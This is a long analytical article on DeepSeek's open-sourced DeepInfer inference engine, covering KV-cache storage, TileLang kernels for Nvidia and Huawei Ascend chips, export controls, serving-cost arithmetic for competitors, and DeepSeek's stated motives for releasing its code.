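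These numbers are consistent with DeepSeek's other published figures. If 2.8% of one cluster's 155 trillion daily tokens are new, as on the Huawei machines, their global entries take up about 3.9 petabytes a day, or 27 a week. The store has room for several times that amount, including extra copies. At V3's 70 kilobytes per token, a single copy of the new entries would fill the store in about nine hours. Reading caches of V3's size at the average rate of 1.8 billion tokens a second would require about 126 terabytes a second, more than ten times the reported peak. DeepSeek could hardly have offered such cheap cached input at this scale by adding drives alone.

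Local caches stay in memory for about 180 seconds, and more than 98% of lookups succeed, so at most 2% of requests need the encoder replay. If each of those requests had 429 new tokens, exact replay would increase the encoder's total work by about 12%, compared with 0.6% for the approximate 128-token replay. With 2,800 new tokens per request, the increases would be about 1.8% and 0.1%. Most of the saving in the encoder therefore comes from keeping local caches in memory for three minutes, while the approximation mainly spares a few users a longer wait.

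### The missing cache manager

Outsiders can download 3FS and the model, and the DeepInfer code includes bounded replay. DeepSeek has described the cache manager but not published its code, so an operator has fast storage and very small caches but must write or find the software that connects them.

There are substitutes. Wu and colleagues connected 3FS to SGLang through Mooncake, although some of their larger tests ended in errors. Alibaba Cloud sells a cache store that works with vLLM and SGLang. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *PolarKV* that the store shortened the wait for the first token by up to 80%.

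A general-purpose cache manager may not suit V4.1-Flash, which needs global entries kept for days and local ones for minutes. In the 605-token agent turn example, one local snapshot took more than twice the space of the new global entries. An operator who stored both kinds for three days would need several times as much space as DeepSeek does for the same traffic.

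## TileLang and support for Huawei chips

DeepInfer supports Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's Ascend 950, but a kernel written for one doesn't work on the other. DeepSeek has reduced the work of supporting both by writing kernels in TileLang, a higher-level language.

### Why a kernel suits only one kind of chip

Engineers usually write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs in CUDA, Nvidia's own programming platform. A compiler turns the code into instructions that only Nvidia's chips understand. Translating those instructions for another chip would rarely give a fast kernel, because the code also depends on how the chip is built. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TileLang*, list four things that the programmer normally has to work out by hand:

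- which of the chip's many parallel threads handles which part of the data
- how to arrange the data in memory so that the threads don't get in one another's way
- which special instructions to use, such as those that multiply small matrices in one operation
- how to load the next data while the chip is still calculating with the last

Each streaming multiprocessor on an Nvidia GPU contains both matrix circuits and ordinary ones, and DeepGEMM constantly moves partial sums between the two. Shan and colleagues explain that Huawei's Ascend chips handle matrix and vector calculations on separate cores that each run their own program. A similar kernel for Ascend would have to pass the sums from one core to another.

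The number of cores also affects a kernel's speed. Shan and Patel (2026) timed memory reads on an Ascend 950PR with 28 matrix cores and 56 vector cores in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. A read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 blocks of work, 182 with 56 blocks, and 391 with 64, probably because the last eight blocks had to wait for a free core. A kernel divided into 128 blocks would run in one pass on the H800's 132 multiprocessors but would need three on the Ascend's 56 vector cores.

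Engineers who move a kernel to Ascend therefore have to tune it again. *SLAI T-Rex*, a project that trained V4 models further on Huawei's chips, used a language model to search for better settings and tested each candidate on real hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports a 6.55% cut in the running time of a common matrix multiplication from changing only how it divided its data.

### Leaving the details to a compiler

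TileLang comes mainly from researchers at Peking University and Microsoft Research. The programmer describes how blocks of data, called tiles, move through the chip and what happens to them. The compiler then makes the four kinds of decision above, though an expert can override it.

Suppose a kernel multiplies two tables of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers. In Wang and colleagues' example, the program divides the result into 64 tiles of 128 by 128. For each one, it repeats three steps 32 times:

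1. Copy a 128-by-32 tile of the first table into fast memory on the chip.
2. Copy a 32-by-128 tile of the second table.
3. Multiply the two and add the result to a running total.

If the chip fetched a number from main memory every time it used one, it would read about 2.1 billion numbers. With tiles, it reads about 17 million, 128 times fewer. This saving is useful on almost any chip, so the programmer can write the steps once. A short annotation makes the compiler overlap copying with multiplication, and the last line specifies the type of chip.

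In tests on Nvidia and AMD chips, Wang and colleagues found that TileLang kernels were about as fast as the chip makers' own libraries, and sometimes faster. Triton, an older language, also lets programmers work with blocks, but it hides the threads and memory layout, which makes kernels difficult to tune.

Someone has to adapt TileLang's compiler to each type of chip, and a kernel's best tile size may differ between chips. But each adaptation works for every TileLang kernel, so a company with 100 kernels and two types of chip doesn't have to write and maintain 200 versions.

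### From prototypes to production

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model with sparse attention, on 29 September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN*. It published the important kernels in both TileLang and CUDA. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) recommended TileLang for "rapid research prototyping". On the model's download page, it directed users who wanted high performance to the CUDA kernels in DeepGEMM and FlashMLA. At that point, TileLang mainly made the new attention method easier to read and change. The Chinese chip makers Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon supported the model on the day of its release.

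By the release of V4 on 24 April 2026, DeepSeek was using TileLang in both training and its live service, according to *DeepSeek V4*. V4's design would have needed hundreds of small PyTorch operations, but DeepSeek replaced most of them with combined kernels written in TileLang.

DeepSeek also improved the compiler to reduce the time the CPU spends checking that data has the right type and shape before a kernel starts. These checks took tens or hundreds of microseconds in Python, but the compiler now generates code that does them in less than one microsecond. V4.1-Flash runs roughly 600 kernels in a prefill pass, so checks of 50 microseconds each would add up to 30 milliseconds of CPU time, compared with 0.6 milliseconds if each took one microsecond.

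Another addition is Z3, a program that proves mathematical statements. For example, if Z3 can prove that a table's length is always a multiple of the tile size, the compiler can leave out the code that handles an incomplete last tile. The proofs add only a few seconds to compilation.

DeepSeek still wrote some of the most demanding kernels in CUDA, including V4's combined kernel for exchanging tokens and running experts. It tested the kernel's method on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips and found it 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast in general use as separate kernels, but published only the CUDA version.

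On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released a version of TileLang and five libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. Three of the libraries were counterparts of FlashMLA, DeepEP and DeepGEMM. The others were TileKernels, for vector calculations and memory access, and DeepSelect, for selecting data. According to 龙's *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, DeepSeek said that every TileLang kernel it used in training now had a fast Ascend version, and that the libraries performed close to the hardware's limits in several important tests. DeepGEMM and DeepEP have separate Ascend repositories, so TileLang has evidently not removed the need for chip-specific code.

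### What runs on the Ascend 950

Huawei makes the Ascend 950 in two main versions with the same processor design. The 950DT, designed for decode and training, has faster memory than the cheaper 950PR, designed for prefill and recommendation systems. Having two versions suits DeepSeek, which runs prefill and decode on separate machines. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR can do 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and has 128 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek and Huawei worked together on a linked group of 128 Ascend 950 chips, as large as the biggest groups DeepSeek uses for decode.

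DeepInfer supported the Ascend 950 from its first day, but less fully than it supported Blackwell. Riley reports that it lacked the two features for identical output on the Ascend chip, and that DeepSeek had run all its published benchmarks on Nvidia's chips.

Kernels that produce identical output are hard to port to another chip because every one has to add numbers in a fixed order. *DeepSeek V4* describes two Nvidia kernels for attention that do this. The first processes each text on a single multiprocessor. The second splits a text over several multiprocessors when too few texts are left to keep the whole chip busy, but adds the results in the same order. It relies on an Nvidia feature that lets neighbouring multiprocessors exchange data quickly, so engineers would need a different design for Ascend.

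On 1 December DeepSeek published the code that serves its live traffic on Ascend, with improvements to kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling. DeepSeek's speed figures for this service cover only two hours, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). They show that the system works well with real users and a mostly full cache, but not how it performs as demand changes over a whole day.

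DeepSeek also said that each Huawei chip earned 118 yuan (about $17) an hour at off-peak prices, TMTPost reported. In October it had reported $38 per GPU-hour, also at off-peak prices. If the October figure is for Blackwell, as seems likely, a Huawei chip earned less than half as much. The requests and the speed per user may also have differed between the two figures. A chip that earns half as much is an equally good investment if it costs half as much to buy and run.

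There is less independent evidence. Shan and colleagues examined a recording of V4 running on 16 Ascend 950DT chips in the spring. The shared expert's calculations ran entirely alongside those of the other experts, so they added no time. A small processor on the chip planned how to divide the attention work, which avoided a slow exchange with the host computer. Huawei also built a communication engine into the chip, so transfers needn't occupy the cores that do the calculations.

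The recording indicates that Huawei's software was well organised at V4's launch, but it does not show what a token cost. Shan and colleagues had speed measurements for Huawei's chips but left the comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200 for a later article. Huawei's benchmarks give the time per decode step, which operators have to divide by the average number of tokens per step in their own service to get the time per token.

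### Export controls and US restrictions

US export controls have shaped DeepSeek's software from the start. Much of the design of DeepEP and V3 is a response to the H800's slow links. The controls also give DeepSeek a reason to use Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei lacks a leading AI lab to prove that its chips can train and run the best models. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

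That forecast depends on how many chips Huawei can make. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck. Better software can't remove this limit, though it can get more tokens out of each chip.

DeepSeek could also lose more of its access to American technology. In June 2026 a panel of US agencies approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to listed companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

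On 20 October, the day DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the US government published an order to remove DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies' computer systems. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) confirms the ban, which doesn't apply to private businesses or individuals, according to *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026). The shared date is probably a coincidence. The order dates from 24 July, according to *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small news site that quotes the official notice.

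The order could still affect people who use DeepSeek's code, because it covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". vLLM and SGLang can use DeepSeek's kernels, some of which, such as DeepGEMM, also work with other companies' models. If officials read that phrase broadly, a supplier might have to remove such kernels before selling a service to an agency, even if the service runs an American model.

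A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres, which makes software for Huawei's chips more valuable to those that had been renting Nvidia's. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a critical report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Both came after the October release, so neither can explain it.

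### A software base for Chinese chips

One explanation for the releases is that DeepSeek wants to build a software base for Chinese chips, an aim it has stated openly. In September it wrote that a new GPU software ecosystem under China's own control first needs a general, simple language that can reach the hardware's full speed. It hoped that TileLang for Ascend would be a model for other AI chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the company said in December that it wanted to help more teams use domestic computing platforms.

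A Chinese company has political reasons to say such things, so its actions are better evidence. The Ascend versions of FlashMLA, DeepEP and DeepGEMM came 19 months after the Nvidia originals, but DeepInfer supported both types of chip at launch, and the production code for Ascend followed six weeks later. DeepSeek also published the Ascend code instead of keeping it for its own service, which saves other users of Huawei's chips months of work.

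The rise in Chinese computing shares that Chu reports is weaker evidence. On 2 December, shares in two of the companies rose by the daily limit for the fifth trading day in a row, so their rally had begun before DeepSeek's announcement.

Some evidence also counts against this explanation. DeepSeek wrote its February 2025 libraries for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and most of the immediate benefit went to owners of those chips, including American companies. In 2026 Nvidia still came first in features and benchmarks. Ordinary engineering reasons explain part of this. Hopper chips were what DeepSeek had in 2025, and it says it tested TileLang on Nvidia's platform first because that platform was mature. So an unfinished Ascend feature is compatible with a serious plan to move to Huawei.

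Support for domestic chips is a convincing reason for DeepSeek's Ascend releases since September 2026, but it does not explain why the company also published a tuned engine for Nvidia's Blackwell chips that is more complete than the one for Ascend. DeepSeek must have had other reasons for publishing its software in the first place.

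## What competitors can gain from the released code

DeepSeek risks losing customers by publishing its engine, since rivals could use the code to match its prices. The size of that risk depends on how much of DeepSeek's low cost comes from the code rather than from things a rival can't download.

### What a GPU earns

V4.1-Flash starts to answer after about 0.4 seconds on average and generates 230 tokens a second, according to DeepSeek figures that 董 (2026) quotes in *DeepSeek把成为斩杀线的本事也开源了*. Riley reports that one cluster handles 155 trillion tokens a day and that revenue is $38 per GPU-hour at DeepSeek's lower, off-peak API prices. The forum summary *DeepInfer* points out that outsiders can't verify these numbers.

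A rival can match DeepSeek's current prices with a much worse engine than DeepInfer. Suppose it rents GPUs for $4 an hour, charges DeepSeek's off-peak prices and has the same mix of cached input, new input and output. It covers its rent if each GPU handles about 11% as many tokens as one of DeepSeek's and customers pay for all of them. At half those prices, it needs 21%. A rival would need an engine as good as DeepInfer only if DeepSeek cut its prices close to its costs.

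DeepSeek didn't publish the number of GPUs in the cluster, what they cost or what share of the tokens came from the cache. The number of GPUs can't be calculated from the two headline figures alone, because it also depends on the average revenue per token. At an average of 1 cent per million tokens, the cluster would take in about $65,000 an hour, which at $38 per GPU per hour means about 1,700 GPUs. At 10 cents, it would have about 17,000. The average depends mostly on the share of tokens that are cached, because cached input is much cheaper.

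In a test by vLLM on a public benchmark of agent tasks, its engine processed up to 130,000 tokens per second per GPU with V4-Pro, counting input and output together. At that rate, processing 155 trillion tokens a day would take roughly 13,800 GPUs. DeepSeek may need far fewer, since V4.1-Flash is a much smaller model, but a live service rarely runs at benchmark speed.

### Why the 2025 figures don't compare

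| | February 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a day | 776 billion, whole service | 155 trillion, one cluster |
| Speed for each user | 20–22 tokens a second | 230 tokens a second |
| Revenue per GPU-hour | $12.90, at R1's full price | $38, at V4.1-Flash's off-peak price |
| Chips | Nvidia H800 | Probably Nvidia Blackwell |
| Parameters used per output token | 37 billion | 16 billion |
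| Input from the cache | 56.3% | Unknown (97.2% on the Huawei machines) |

The number of tokens grew 200-fold, but the computation required grew much less. If 97.2% of the tokens also came from the cache in October, the chips had to process about 4.3 trillion uncached tokens a day, 16 times the 266 billion uncached input tokens of February 2025.

Revenue per GPU-hour nearly tripled, and better chips alone could explain an increase of that size. In September 2025 LMSYS reported that SGLang generated 13,386 tokens a second per GPU with V3 and R1 on Nvidia's GB200, 4.8 times its H100 result. Some of this gain came from smaller number formats, but with the older formats SGLang still generated 9,087 tokens a second per GPU, more than three times the H100 figure.

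V4.1-Flash also uses fewer than half as many parameters per output token as V3, which lowers the cost of each token, and DeepSeek charges a different price for it. In 2025 DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each GPU, so its revenue was 6.5 times the rent. With revenue of $38 per GPU per hour, the ratio would be the same if a GPU cost about $5.90 an hour. DeepSeek's margin over chip costs has improved only if it pays less than that.

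### 128 GPUs and enough customers

According to DeepSeek, a rival needs at least 128 Blackwell or Ascend 950 chips to run DeepInfer efficiently, half for prefill and half for decode. It also needs enough customers to keep the chips in use.

Suppose a company rents 128 GPUs at $4 an hour each, and together they generate 3.2 billion output tokens an hour at full load. That is about 13,900 tokens a second for each decode GPU, close to SGLang's GB200 result for V3. The rent is $512 an hour, or 16 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the prompts.

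| Situation | Output tokens an hour | GPUs | Rent an hour | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs full | 3.2 billion | 128 | $512 | $0.16 |
| Half the demand, same GPUs | 1.6 billion | 128 | $512 | $0.32 |
| Half the demand, fewer GPUs, each 20% slower | 1.6 billion | 80 | $320 | $0.20 |
| All GPUs full, engine 20% slower | 2.56 billion | 128 | $512 | $0.20 |

With half the demand, the cost per token doubles. Smaller batches give each customer a faster answer, but the company doesn't sell any more tokens. It could return some GPUs, but it would then fall below the efficient size, and each remaining GPU would do less work. The third row assumes 20% less work per GPU.

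A company with a 20% slower engine and full machines pays 20 cents, compared with 32 cents for a company with the best engine and half-empty machines. Finding customers therefore matters more to a small provider than switching to DeepInfer. To fill the 128 GPUs, it would need enough traffic to generate 3.2 billion tokens an hour, or 77 billion a day, nearly half of what DeepSeek's whole service generated on the day it described in 2025.

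A large cloud company can fill quiet hours with other work, such as training or processing documents overnight. A start-up that sells only access to V4.1-Flash has fewer options, though it could offer discounts for work that can wait.

The rival also needs a good cache. If a smaller store deletes conversations sooner and the share of cached input falls from 97.2% to 90%, the prefill machines have to process about 3.6 times as much input. A company that needed 64 GPUs for prefill would need almost 230 to serve the same customers. A rival could copy DeepSeek's kernels exactly and still have much higher costs if it deletes old conversations too soon or sends returning users to the wrong machine.

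### Three engines for V4.1-Flash

Companies that wanted to sell access to V4.1-Flash didn't have to wait for DeepInfer. DeepSeek released the model on 9 September 2026, and SGLang supported it from the start, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026). vLLM also had a launch-day version. The three engines compare as follows:

| | DeepInfer | vLLM | SGLang |
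|---|---|---|---|
| Models | V4.1-Flash | Many | Many |
| Chips for V4.1-Flash | Nvidia Blackwell, Huawei Ascend 950 | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell, AMD MI300X to MI355X | Nvidia chips including the older H200 and H20 |
| Use | Fixed batches of prompts | Live server or fixed batches | Live server or fixed batches |
| Separate prefill and decode | Operators must write the connecting code | Included | Included |
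| Stored KV caches | Not released | In ordinary memory or on disk | In ordinary memory or a Mooncake store |

Both general engines can also run V4.1-Flash on far fewer than 128 GPUs. The model is hard to fit into memory because, besides the 552 billion parameters in its main body, it has another 196 billion in Engram, a set of lookup tables for sequences of two to four tokens. The whole model takes up about 511 gigabytes. vLLM's recipe for it moves the Engram tables to the host machine's ordinary memory, so two Blackwell GPUs are enough.

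The recipe also covers a workstation with a single GB300 chip, which keeps some of the experts in ordinary memory. It gives a single user about 90 tokens a second, or 16 users about 420 in total. In the example above, each of the 128 GPUs averages nearly 7,000 tokens a second, about 16 times the workstation's total for 16 users. The workstation is useful for a laboratory that wants to keep its data private, but it can't compete on price.

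For larger services, the recipe lists settings that engineers tested with simulated agents. The largest setup uses 64 GB300 GPUs, half for prefill and half for decode, to serve 10,888 agents at once. DeepSeek's stated minimum is 128 GPUs, and this setup indicates that the minimum depends on DeepSeek's own configuration and may not apply to other engines. But the recipe doesn't give the cost per token, so this doesn't prove that 64 GPUs are enough for an efficient service.

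These settings also include substitutes for some of the code that DeepSeek withheld. An Nvidia router keeps each conversation on the same prefill machines for up to four hours, so they can reuse the conversation's cache. vLLM's developers tested saving caches to disk, restarting the server and loading them again. The answers matched the originals, but the test used only four H200 GPUs and 8 gibibytes of ordinary memory for the cache.

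The general engines also lack some features. On AMD's chips, vLLM can't yet use DSpark's selective checking, so it always checks all five guesses. SGLang's newest router has no limit on how many requests a customer may send, according to LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026). Adding these features would take much less work than writing a server for DeepInfer.

A company that wants to serve customers now is better off with vLLM or SGLang on almost any hardware. DeepInfer makes more sense for processing large fixed batches on Blackwell chips, or as a reference for engineers improving another engine. Owners of Ascend 950 chips have the strongest reason to consider it, because DeepSeek released additional code for those chips in December.

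### An open engine at the top of a speed ranking

Even before DeepInfer, open engines could outperform private ones. In 2026 the vLLM project described how DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, used the vLLM engine to top a ranking by Artificial Analysis, which tests AI services. DigitalOcean served DeepSeek's V3.2 at up to 230 tokens a second per user, more than four times the speed most other providers reported. It also came first among the 12 providers tested with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

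Much of the work on V3.2 was combining kernels. With very few users, the GPU spent more time starting small kernels than doing calculations. The engineers cut the number of kernels per layer from about 33 to about 10, which raised the speed for one user on four GB200 chips from 85.8 to 109.3 tokens a second. On a server with eight B300 chips, speculative decoding raised the speed from 125 to 234 tokens a second. Running prefill and decode on separate chips, with longer drafts, raised it to 262.

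vLLM's developers said they had added these improvements to its public version or were about to, so any other provider could use them. This is good evidence that an engine doesn't have to be private to be fast. It is weaker evidence about cost, because the ranking measured how quickly one user receives an answer, and the fastest setup is rarely the cheapest. The developers also wrote the account themselves, and some of the slower providers may have been using vLLM or SGLang with worse settings.

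DeepSeek's figure for V4.1-Flash also happens to be 230 tokens a second. That figure is an average for a service with a huge number of users, which is much harder to achieve than the same speed in a test with few users, although DigitalOcean's result was for V3.2, which uses more than twice as many parameters per output token.

### What other engines have adopted

Other engines use a lot of DeepSeek's code, but most of it became public before DeepInfer. vLLM's settings for V4.1-Flash on Blackwell use FlashMLA's attention kernels and DeepGEMM's combined kernel for experts and communication. Some of these settings run on versions of vLLM dated 12 and 19 October, so they can't have depended on DeepInfer, which was released on 20 October.

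The same is true of the main techniques in DeepInfer. vLLM and SGLang had both added DSpark with variable-length checking by August. vLLM had a working version of bounded replay on AMD's chips by 13 October, a week before DeepSeek published its own code. Its developers had evidently been able to build it from the description in DeepSeek's paper and the model itself.

It is unclear whether any cloud company uses DeepInfer's engine code. The Apache licence lets a company copy parts such as the scheduler and run them on its own servers without disclosing it. The best public evidence of reuse comes from other open-source projects, because their developers work in public.

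SGLang's version 1.0, released on 4 December 2026, combines features that its developers had built over the previous year or more. Its unified cache, for example, dates from August. In November the developers published improvements for V4.1 on the H200 and a version of the H20, neither of which DeepInfer supports. Their post "More Than DeepInfer" suggests that they see DeepSeek's engine as a competitor.

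DeepInfer is more likely to influence the market by providing code and ideas to projects such as SGLang than by replacing them. SGLang runs on more than 400,000 GPUs, according to its developers, and supports chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google, Huawei and Moore Threads. In November LMSYS founded a consortium to support SGLang, with members including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Meta.

Independent testers also used vLLM. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* includes a test of V4.1-Flash on eight of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs, four for prefill and four for decode. The test used vLLM with Nvidia's Dynamo software, in a version from 16 October, so it does not show whether the testers would have chosen DeepInfer a week later.

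### How much of its lead DeepSeek gave away

董 thinks DeepSeek gave away a real advantage. Competitors with only the weights would have had to use engineers' time and machines to work out how to run the model well. Now they can read how DeepSeek did it and adapt the code to their own service.

The released code's value to competitors depends a lot on when it comes out. When V4 was released, outside engineers needed about six weeks to tune their engines, during which a company with its own tuned engine could undercut everyone else. DeepSeek published DeepInfer 41 days after V4.1-Flash, so its head start was about as long as competitors had needed to catch up with V4.

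DeepSeek has promised to publish the code for its future models, but Global Times reports no timetable. If the next model's code comes out on launch day, DeepSeek will lose most of that head start, and competitors will gain much more than if the code comes out six weeks later again. The timing of the next release will probably affect DeepSeek's prices more than the release of DeepInfer did.

The opposing view is that DeepSeek's lead rests mainly on its scale, the design of its models and how it operates its clusters. The calculation with 128 GPUs supports the argument about scale, since a company with more users can fill its machines more easily. DeepSeek also plans to build a 1-gigawatt data centre campus in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to Kotov (2026) in *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. That is at least 1,250 times the smallest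 efficient deployment. DeepSeek is also developing its own inference chip to depend less on Nvidia and Huawei.

Model design protects DeepSeek only from some competitors. Anyone who hosts V4.1-Flash gets its small KV cache and low-compute prefill along with the weights. A company with its own model, such as Moonshot, would have to train a new one to get the same efficiency, and DeepInfer's kernels would be of limited use to it until then. It could still use the scheduler, because keeping the CPU one step ahead of the GPU works with any model.

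Operations are harder to copy from a description because a competitor has to adjust DeepSeek's caching and load-balancing methods to its own customers and test them under real load. In 2025 SGLang's developers came within a few percent of DeepSeek's speed under fixed conditions, but shifting demand remained a problem for more than a year.

On the available evidence, the release probably does DeepSeek little harm in the short term, because competitors already had good engines for V4.1-Flash and the missing parts are the ones that depend most on scale. Testing DeepInfer and vLLM with the same chips and traffic would measure the engine's value more directly. If DeepInfer were 20% faster, for example, a host whose machines are fully used could save about a sixth of its chip costs by adopting the improvements. Large cloud companies with Blackwell chips would benefit most, because they already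 have the customers, storage and engineers to use the improvements.

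## Why DeepSeek gives its serving software away

Even if publishing DeepInfer does DeepSeek little harm, preparing the code for outsiders took time that its engineers could have spent on the next model. DeepSeek has given different reasons for its releases at different times.

### What DeepSeek has said

In February 2025 DeepSeek told other developers that "every line shared becomes collective momentum that accelerates the journey". The journey was toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can. DeepSeek was saying that sharing code would speed up everyone's progress, including its own.

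In April 2025, DeepSeek expressed gratitude for open-source software, writing that its progress would have been impossible without it because its training system relies on PyTorch and its engine on vLLM. It added that the February releases had led to collaborations and "valuable bug fixes".

By October 2026 DeepSeek was writing about benefits to society as a whole. 杨 reports that it wanted to help companies run models on their own machines or in the cloud, reduce computing costs and energy use, and make AI affordable to more people. In the English announcement, quoted by Global Times, DeepSeek hoped that AI services would become "more equitable, transparent, and trustworthy".

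Two of the October aims, saving energy and widening access, partly conflict. Better software reduces the energy needed per token, but total energy use may still rise if lower prices attract many new users. If they attract few, the software saves energy but hardly widens access. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that further price cuts would increase demand very little, which supports the energy argument more than the access argument.

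### Liang Wenfeng's account

Liang gave his fullest public explanation in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. He said that keeping technology secret protects a company only temporarily, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that learns by inventing things. He thought the company lost nothing by publishing and earned respect for it. He also said DeepSeek would not switch to closed models. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time, so he wasn't trying to reassure shareholders.

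In July 2026 a transcript of a meeting between Liang and potential investors spread online. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek didn't confirm it, but *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) cites an institution that had invested in DeepSeek and vouched for it. The remarks are therefore probably genuine, although the transcript has gaps and obvious transcription errors. Liang also wanted money from this audience, which gave him a reason to tell them that openness was harmless.

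According to *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文(完整版)*, the longest version of the transcript, Liang presented openness as a form of restraint. He thought AI might one day account for 10% or 20% of the world's economic output. He argued that a company that tries to take 5% for itself will lose to one that offers the same service and accepts 1%, which will in turn lose to one that accepts 0.1%. The lower limit is the income a company needs to survive. This is mainly an argument for low prices. It supports openness only if, as Liang also assumed, a company that tries to keep everything will meet so much resistance that it fails.

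In 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang says that DeepSeek sets its API prices so that a server earns back its purchase price in ten months, and that Nvidia's chips last about five years for accounting purposes. Five years is six times ten months, which is probably what he meant when he said that DeepSeek made "six times" profit.

Suppose DeepSeek spends $1 on a task and charges $6 for it. An outside host that spends $7 on the same task can't match that price, so DeepSeek loses no revenue by giving the host its model. If DeepSeek charged $100, a host with costs of $20 could easily undercut it. Liang acknowledged that openness would reduce DeepSeek's profits in that case. He believed that the current price left independent hosts no profit, and that the costs of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent were several times DeepSeek's.

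The figures DeepSeek published in October fit this account poorly. At $38 an hour, a GPU earns about $277,000 in ten months, far more than a Blackwell GPU and its share of a server normally cost. Even a much less efficient host that rents its GPUs could probably make a profit at DeepSeek's prices. Either DeepSeek's margins had grown well beyond Liang's standard by October, or the $38 comes from a busy cluster and the average across all of DeepSeek's machines is much lower. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many GPUs DeepSeek owns and what it paid for them. If margins have grown, openness now puts more of DeepSeek's income at risk than Liang told investors in May.

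### Making the models cheaper to adopt

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, as with printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other, so a company that sells one can profit from giving the other away.

Suppose a hospital group would pay up to $100,000 a year to run an AI assistant on its own machines. The chips cost $60,000 a year and the engineers needed to make the model run well cost $50,000, so the group decides against the project. Free serving software then cuts the engineering cost to $20,000. The total falls to $80,000, the group goes ahead, and the chip maker earns $60,000.

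DeepSeek earns nothing from this sale, because the hospital group also gets the model for free. DeepSeek sells access to models on its own machines, and better free software helps competitors that sell the same thing. The complement explanation therefore works only if wide use of the models benefits DeepSeek indirectly. Developers who get used to a model elsewhere may later choose DeepSeek's own API, and chip makers are more likely to optimise their software for a widely used model. Companies that refuse to send data to China can't use DeepSeek's API anyway, so DeepSeek loses nothing if they run the model themselves.

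Liang has often said he wants others to build on DeepSeek's work. In 2024 he told his interviewer that DeepSeek would concentrate on basic models while other companies built products for businesses and consumers. By 2026 he hoped thousands or even tens of thousands of companies would do so, according to 刘 (2026), *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*. He didn't say how DeepSeek would profit from their success.

If adoption were the main aim, DeepSeek would release code for the chips most companies own, with a working server, on the day each model comes out. Its cooperation with vLLM and SGLang before the V4 launch fits that aim well, but DeepInfer has no server, leaves out the widely used Hopper chips and came out weeks after the model it runs.

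### Protecting the models' reputation

When an outside host runs a DeepSeek model badly, customers may blame the model. Liang reportedly told investors that he hoped other companies would host DeepSeek's models, even in competition with DeepSeek. He worried only that they might get details wrong, which would make the answers worse or the service too expensive.

If this concern drives DeepSeek's releases, we would expect the company to publish anything that affects the answers, while it can withhold code that affects only speed and cost. The October release closely matches this pattern. It includes deepseek-recipe, which makes outside services behave like the official API, as well as the sampler, structured output and the kernels for reproducible results. It omits the cache manager and the load balancing between copies of the model, which have almost no effect on the text a user receives but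 greatly affect the service's cost and the user's wait.

The timing fits a concern for reputation less well. Outside hosts could serve V4.1-Flash for nearly six weeks before deepseek-recipe came out. Customers form opinions of a model in its first weeks, so a company worried mainly about its reputation would have published the converter first.

Moonshot has this problem too. In 2025 it released K2 Vendor Verifier, which compares outside hosts' versions of its K2 model with its own, particularly in how reliably they call tools. The verifier detects hosts' mistakes after they happen, while deepseek-recipe is meant to prevent them.

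### Sharing the upkeep

Outsiders, including engineers at Tencent and Nvidia, improved DeepSeek's first libraries within the year. On 19 March 2025, less than four weeks after the first release, Red Hat published *How we optimized vLLM for DeepSeek-R1*. In it, Goin, Shaw and colleagues (2025) described their plans to build DeepSeek's libraries into vLLM and called work on DeepSeek's models a top priority for their team and the wider vLLM community.

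vLLM had nearly 2,000 contributors by the time it completed the move to its new engine, according to robertnishihara in *vLLM Completes Migration to V1 Engine with DeepSeek Serving at 2.2k Tokens/Second*. That is more people than DeepSeek could hire, but their work reduces DeepSeek's upkeep only if DeepSeek can use it. DeepSeek can add a faster DeepEP kernel directly to its service, but an improvement to vLLM's scheduler is much harder to transfer because DeepSeek's engine diverged from vLLM years ago.

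If shared upkeep is an important motive, DeepSeek should publish the parts that many people can run and test, and keep private those that work only on its own cluster. It has largely done this, starting with libraries that fit into other engines and withholding the code most closely tied to its internal systems.

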